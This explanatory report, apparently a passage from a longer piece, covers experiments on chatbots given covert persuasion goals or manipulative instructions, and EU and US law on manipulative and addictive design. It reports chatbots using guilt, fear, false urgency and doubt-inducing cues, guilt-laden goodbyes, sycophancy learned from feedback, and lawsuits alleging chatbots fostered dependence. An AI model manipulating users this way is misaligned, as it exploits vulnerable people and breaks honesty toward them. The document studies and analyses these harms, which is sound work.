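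The cards are a demanding comparison because they contain one-sided information. A chatbot that does no better than the cards may still have changed people's minds, but the conversation added nothing to the effect of the information alone.

In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a small real bonus on their strategy, or ask to discuss it with a financial adviser. In the health task, they compared two invented supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects. They could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply, or ask to consult a health adviser. In the policy task, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.

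| Subject | Opinions, compared with the cards | Petition or request for advice | Spending the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both chatbots changed more | No detectable difference | More with both chatbots |
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed more | More signatures with both chatbots | No detectable difference |
| Health | Mixed | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The effects were strongest in finance. The model with manipulative instructions strengthened existing preferences in more people than the model with only a covert goal, but the two did equally well at reversing preferences and at getting people to stake their bonus. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some of the effect came from explaining the funds well, as a good adviser would.

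In the health task, the model with only a covert goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening the preferences of people who were undecided or already leaned towards the supplement it favoured. This does not mean that the chatbot put people off that supplement. The model with manipulative instructions, however, reversed more preferences than the cards did.

The health cards may explain much of this, because they presented their arguments as reviews from people in a focus group, whereas the finance cards quoted analysts and the policy cards summarised search results. Shoppers may find another customer's experience of a supplement more convincing than a chatbot's account of it. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.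 A company might be able to make a health chatbot more persuasive by relaxing those safeguards.

Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. In the health and policy tasks, for example, Indian participants were more willing to act or spend money, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. But these comparisons combined the chatbot groups with the group that read cards, so they don't show that AI manipulated one population more easily than another.

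### Why counting tactics did not predict their effect

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model search the chatbot's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an opposing group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They counted cues only in the policy conversations because they had checked the judging model's accuracy only on that subject.

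The model with manipulative instructions used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies, and the model with only a covert goal did so in 8.8%, so developers can't assume that a chatbot will avoid manipulation just because nobody told it to manipulate people. But the higher rate of cues made no detectable difference to how many people changed their opinions, signed the petition or donated.

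Part of the reason is that different cues went with different results. When the model made people doubt their surroundings or attacked an opposing group, they were more likely to end up agreeing with it. When it appealed to fear or guilt, they were less likely to. A total that counts all these cues equally mixes tactics that may work with tactics that may backfire. However, the researchers did not assign the cues at random, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who had already resisted its other arguments. They also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some could be due to chance.

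The list of cues also leaves out harmless-looking ways of influencing people. In the book experiment, thin descriptions of rival books were among the best predictors of a sale, but they would not have counted as cues. A seller's chatbot could therefore pass this kind of test and still steer customers effectively.

Developers also need to test a chatbot on the subject it will advise people about, since the health results would not have predicted the finance results well.

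### Whether harmless tests say much about real harm

Both experiments kept the stakes low. In the finance task, American participants could risk at most a $1 bonus. The funds and supplements were fictional, so participants had no earlier experience of them to compare with the chatbot's claims.

Such tests could exaggerate a chatbot's influence. Participants in the book experiment were not allowed to look up reviews, and those in the policy experiment could not leave the browser window. Someone investing a pension could ask a friend, read another source or follow Herbert Simon's father's rule of signing nothing until the salesman has gone. In DeepMind's policy experiment, both chatbots changed views and won signatures, but neither detectably increased donations, which suggests that chatbots change opinions more easily than they persuade people to give money.

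The tests could also understate how much chatbots influence people in real life. The sponsored books were a random selection, whereas an advertiser would promote each product to the people most likely to want it. A user may have trusted the same chatbot for months before it recommends anything. People who are ill or in debt may be less able to resist than paid volunteers who know the task will soon be over. Expensive decisions are often complicated, so people depend more on advice when making them.

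The book experiment is therefore good evidence about cheap products that differ little from one another, since many real purchases are no more important than the one it tested. It is much weaker evidence about mortgages or medicines. Akbulut and colleagues note that small individual harms might add up to a large one across society. That depends on whether people are worse off with what they bought, and neither experiment followed them long enough to show this.

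Advertisers are starting to collect evidence from real purchases. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer credited to ChatGPT advertisements than its average for search advertising. Those customers may include people who would have joined anyway. OpenAI and its partners are exploring experiments that compare geographical areas, which could show how many extra sales the advertisements cause. If companies compared refunds and cancellations in the same areas, they could also learn how many of those customers regretted buying.

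## How the law defines manipulative and addictive design

Legal definitions of manipulative design usually set conditions about the type of service, the type of decision or the amount of harm. A customer who regrets what a chatbot sold her may therefore have no legal claim, even if designers would call its sales pitch a dark pattern. Infinite scroll meets some of these conditions but not others, as does a chatbot that says it will be lonely when a user says goodbye.

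### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025, the European Commission published its interpretation of the ban in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. These guidelines are not binding, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

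A practice is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
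4. The result is significant harm to those people or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The guidelines do not rule on infinite scroll or on goodbyes, so the table applies their reasoning.

| Condition | Infinite scroll | Guilt-laden goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Not by itself, since ordinary code can load more posts, but the ranking system behind it probably counts | Yes |
| Technique | Arguable: it exploits a bias, but users can see it | Probably: the chatbot makes a false claim about its feelings |
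| Distorted behaviour | Plausible for people who often stay much longer than they meant to | Doubtful for an extra minute, stronger if a user keeps losing sleep |
| Significant harm | Hard to show for a typical adult | Hard to show unless the user is in crisis or becomes dependent |

The second condition does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn approval when it is trained on human feedback. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation for the point about training data. If the behaviour is incidental, the provider has a defence as long as it took suitable precautions against any likely significant harm. A company that trained on thumbs-up clicks without testing for sycophancy would struggle to use that defence.

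The ban also covers influence that people recognise but cannot control or resist. The guidelines list altering people's sense of time as an example of a subliminal technique, which is similar to how some users lose track of time while scrolling.

For the third condition, the European Commission borrows from consumer law. Authorities have to prove only that the technique was likely to change the behaviour of an average person in the group it affects, not that it actually changed anyone's behaviour. When a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, authorities can instead consider the effect on a particular person. This matters for chatbots, because a message that most people would dismiss may keep a lonely user awake all night.

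### What counts as significant harm

The harm condition excludes more practices than any other. The Act does not define "significant harm", but the guidelines list five considerations: how severe the harm is, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold, while encouraging suicide is well above it.

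The Commission's guidelines treat some companion chatbots as potentially prohibited and others as outside the ban. In one example, a potentially prohibited app imitates human emotions, makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide among the possible results. In another, an app outside the ban also imitates people and makes its users more engaged, but is unlikely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The same sentence about being lonely could therefore be legal in one app and illegal in another, depending on what else the app does and how it is likely to affect its users.

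To settle the question, a company needs evidence about outcomes, which it can't get by reading its chatbot's messages. The evidence so far gives little support for significant harm to the average user. In the goodbye experiment, people stayed less than half a minute longer when the chatbot begged them to stay than when it gave a neutral farewell. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state only slightly.

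Small harms to millions of people do not clearly add up to a significant harm. The guidelines treat scale as relevant, but also require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A regulator would therefore do better to build its case around the people who suffer most, such as those who lose hours a day or the young woman whose chatbot threatened to kill itself.

There would also need to be a plausible causal link between the design and the harm. The guidelines do not hold a provider responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in her life that the provider could not have known about. In studies of heavy users, it is also hard to tell whether the product or something else in their lives caused the harm.

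Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it does not require that the system impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, since vulnerable people may already be less able to make one. It does still require significant harm. Loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

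The European Commission says that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. The guidelines' examples include a system that simulates emotions with children, fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they stay, and a game that uses unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively. Making a child feel guilty for saying goodbye therefore carries more legal risk than doing the same to a lonely adult.

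### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A design can violate the article without causing significant harm. Infinite scroll could do so if it keeps people on an app longer than they planned.

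However, Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and online marketplaces, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. A private chat isn't spread to the public, so a chatbot's goodbye probably falls outside the article. A companion app that lets users publish characters for others might count as a platform for that feature, but it's uncertain whether Article 25 would then cover the conversations themselves.

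Article 25 also excludes practices that the EU's data protection law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. The directive applies to most dealings between businesses and consumers, so the exclusion removes much of what the article seems to forbid.

The Commission's case against TikTok relied on another part of the Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to physical and mental well-being. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points out that Article 34, which contains the duty to assess risks, does not mention addictive design. However, Recital 83, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

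On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act, the first time the EU had treated addictive design as a violation in its own right, according to *Beyond Transparency*. The finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. In the Commission's view, TikTok did not adequately assess and reduce the risks these features create (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

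This is easier to prove than manipulation because the Commission can examine TikTok's risk assessments and check whether its safeguards work, without having to show that infinite scroll impaired a particular person's decision. But a preliminary finding is closer to a formal accusation than a verdict, since the company can still reply and offer changes. In November, the Chinese press report *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) still described the finding as preliminary.

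### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

In August 2025, "addictive design" had no official legal definition, according to *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission has since used the term in two proposals: the KIDS Act, on children's safety online, and the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

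Some lawyers think existing law was already sufficient. Esposito and Ferreira (2025), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive should prohibit highly engaging dark patterns as undue influence. The directive protects "transactional decisions", and it may be unclear whether scrolling counts as one, since it costs no money. The Digital Fairness Act would settle this by stating that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Scrolling for another half hour and staying to comfort a chatbot would both qualify.

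The proposal would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 10 closely resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. It would therefore cover chatbots. An annex would ban specific deceptive designs in all circumstances. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of false claims that a product has almost sold out. The Commission could add designs to the annex without new legislation.

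The proposal also broadens the definition of vulnerability to include any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement might therefore count under the proposal, even though loneliness does not count under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

For addictive features, the proposal relies mainly on users' choices. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a switch that turns these features off. In a draft that 张 reports on, the switch would have covered autoplay, streaks, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and AI systems that simulate a relationship to encourage further interaction. Under that draft, an adult could stop an AI companion from sending guilt-inducing goodbye messages, but the company could still send them to everyone who hadn't turned them off.

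Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves too much of the work to users. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. The evidence on phone time limits supports her, since most platforms already offer them but few people set them. A stronger rule would require companies to ship the features switched off and let people turn them on. That would be a slight nuisance to the many people who find features such as autoplay convenient.

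The Commission estimates that the proposals would prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including the value of their lost time. The estimated recurring cost to businesses is €678 million a year. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposals are not yet law. As of 12 November, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions. The rules would apply only a year after the Act entered into force.

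### The United States: the FTC and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a 2022 FTC staff report, describes dark patterns as designs that trick or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise have made and that may cause harm. To win a case, the FTC still has to prove deception or unfairness.

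A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Infinite scroll contains no false statement, so a deception claim fits it poorly. An unfairness claim is possible but difficult, because a company would reply that anyone can close the app and that many people like the feature. The chatbot's guilt-laden goodbye contains a falsehood, but the FTC would have to show that reasonable users believed it, or at least that it misled them about something important. A user can know that a chatbot has no feelings and still find it hard to leave. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm is also not ordinarily enough to make a practice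 unfair.

The clearest cases therefore involve money. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons that led players to buy things by accident. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their consent and made it hard to cancel. A chatbot that starts a quarrel just before a user's free messages run out would resemble these cases more than one that only keeps the user talking.

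That September the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Members of Congress introduced the Addictive Design Act in July 2026, but a bill does not change companies' duties unless it becomes law.

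California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue.

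| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is not human | When a reasonable person might be misled, and to all known minors | At the start, though no more than once a day is necessary |
| Reminder during long chats | Every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break | Every three hours for all users |
| Suicide and self-harm | The operator must have a protocol | The operator must have a protocol |
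| Who can sue | People whom a violation injures | The state's attorney general |

Neither law bans chatbot messages that make users feel guilty for leaving. A chatbot can give the required notice that it isn't human and then say it will miss the user terribly. Labels did little to make the bookselling chatbot less persuasive, so the notices may not weaken this appeal much either. The original version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

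Other state laws are also narrower than their wording suggests. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern broadly, as an interface with the substantial effect of impairing a user's autonomy or choice. But this definition mainly prevents companies from relying on consent obtained through such an interface, so it does not make a manipulative feed illegal. California's SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds" for minors, but it defines them as feeds that use personal data to recommend posts. An endless chronological feed could therefore fall outside the definition.

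### What the lawsuits have established

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman known in court as K.G.M. She had sued, saying that the design of Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and contributed to her depression and distorted view of her body. 张 reports that K.G.M. was awarded $6 million and that, according to testimony, she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

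In a negligence case like K.G.M.'s, the jury decides whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether this was a substantial cause of the harm, so K.G.M.'s lawyers did not have to prove that infinite scroll was manipulative. They focused on design partly because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. The verdict may influence settlements in thousands of similar cases, but it concerns one person's history and did not establish that the same features harm most users. Both companies said they would appeal.

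In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. That case centred on Meta's public statements about children's safety from sexual exploitation, so it is less relevant to addictive design. Four states, including California and Colorado, accuse Meta of deliberately making Facebook and Instagram addictive to minors, and 张 reports that they are asking for $1.4 trillion. That figure is not based on any court's finding of harm.

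In the best-known chatbot case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true only to decide whether she could pursue them. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

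Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's owner that month, alleging that it had endangered children and misled the public. Families have also sued OpenAI in California's state courts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it, validated his despair and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The complaint describes sycophancy and attachment much as researchers do, but it doesn't show how a jury would separate the chatbot's influence from other influences on him.

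### Free speech

Companies argue that rules on addictive design restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. They say a social network exercises judgement when it orders posts, as a newspaper editor does when choosing what goes on the front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression. But it left open whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

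Supporters of regulation reply that a rule against endless scrolling leaves every post available and favours no opinion. That argument is harder to make for some other interface rules. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds as a whole, partly because whether a feed expresses anything depends on how it works. But it blocked a provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because that provision singled out particular information.

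The objection is stronger for the chatbot's goodbye, because a legislature would have to restrict certain words to ban it, and a companion that says "I'll miss you" may be playing the role its user asked for. Regulators could answer that consumer law already forbids false statements that mislead customers, and that a company that sells a chatbot's affection is making claims about a product. A rule against pretending to suffer so that a customer will stay or pay would be easier to defend than a ban on simulated emotion.

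Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The judge in Garcia's case said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that it was. Even if the output isn't the company's speech, users may have a right to receive it, so a broad ban could still fail.

### Vagueness

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects that "addictive" design has no clear boundary. In a statement on the Digital Fairness Act, ITIF (2026) argues that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. It adds that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction.

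The point about diagnosis is correct, but a consumer law can address unwanted use whether or not anyone is ill. The objection to vague wording is harder to answer. Such wording could also describe a novel meant to keep readers up too late, and a company can't tell in advance how much use a regulator will consider excessive.

Legislators can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming specific features. A company knows whether its app has autoplay, and it can let users turn it off without working out whether they are addicted. Naming features works less well for chatbots. If a rule forbids "Please don't leave", a model can learn to say instead that it was just about to mention something important, which was more effective in the goodbye experiment. A general ban on manipulation would cover both replies, but companies would find it harder to tell in advance what it forbids.
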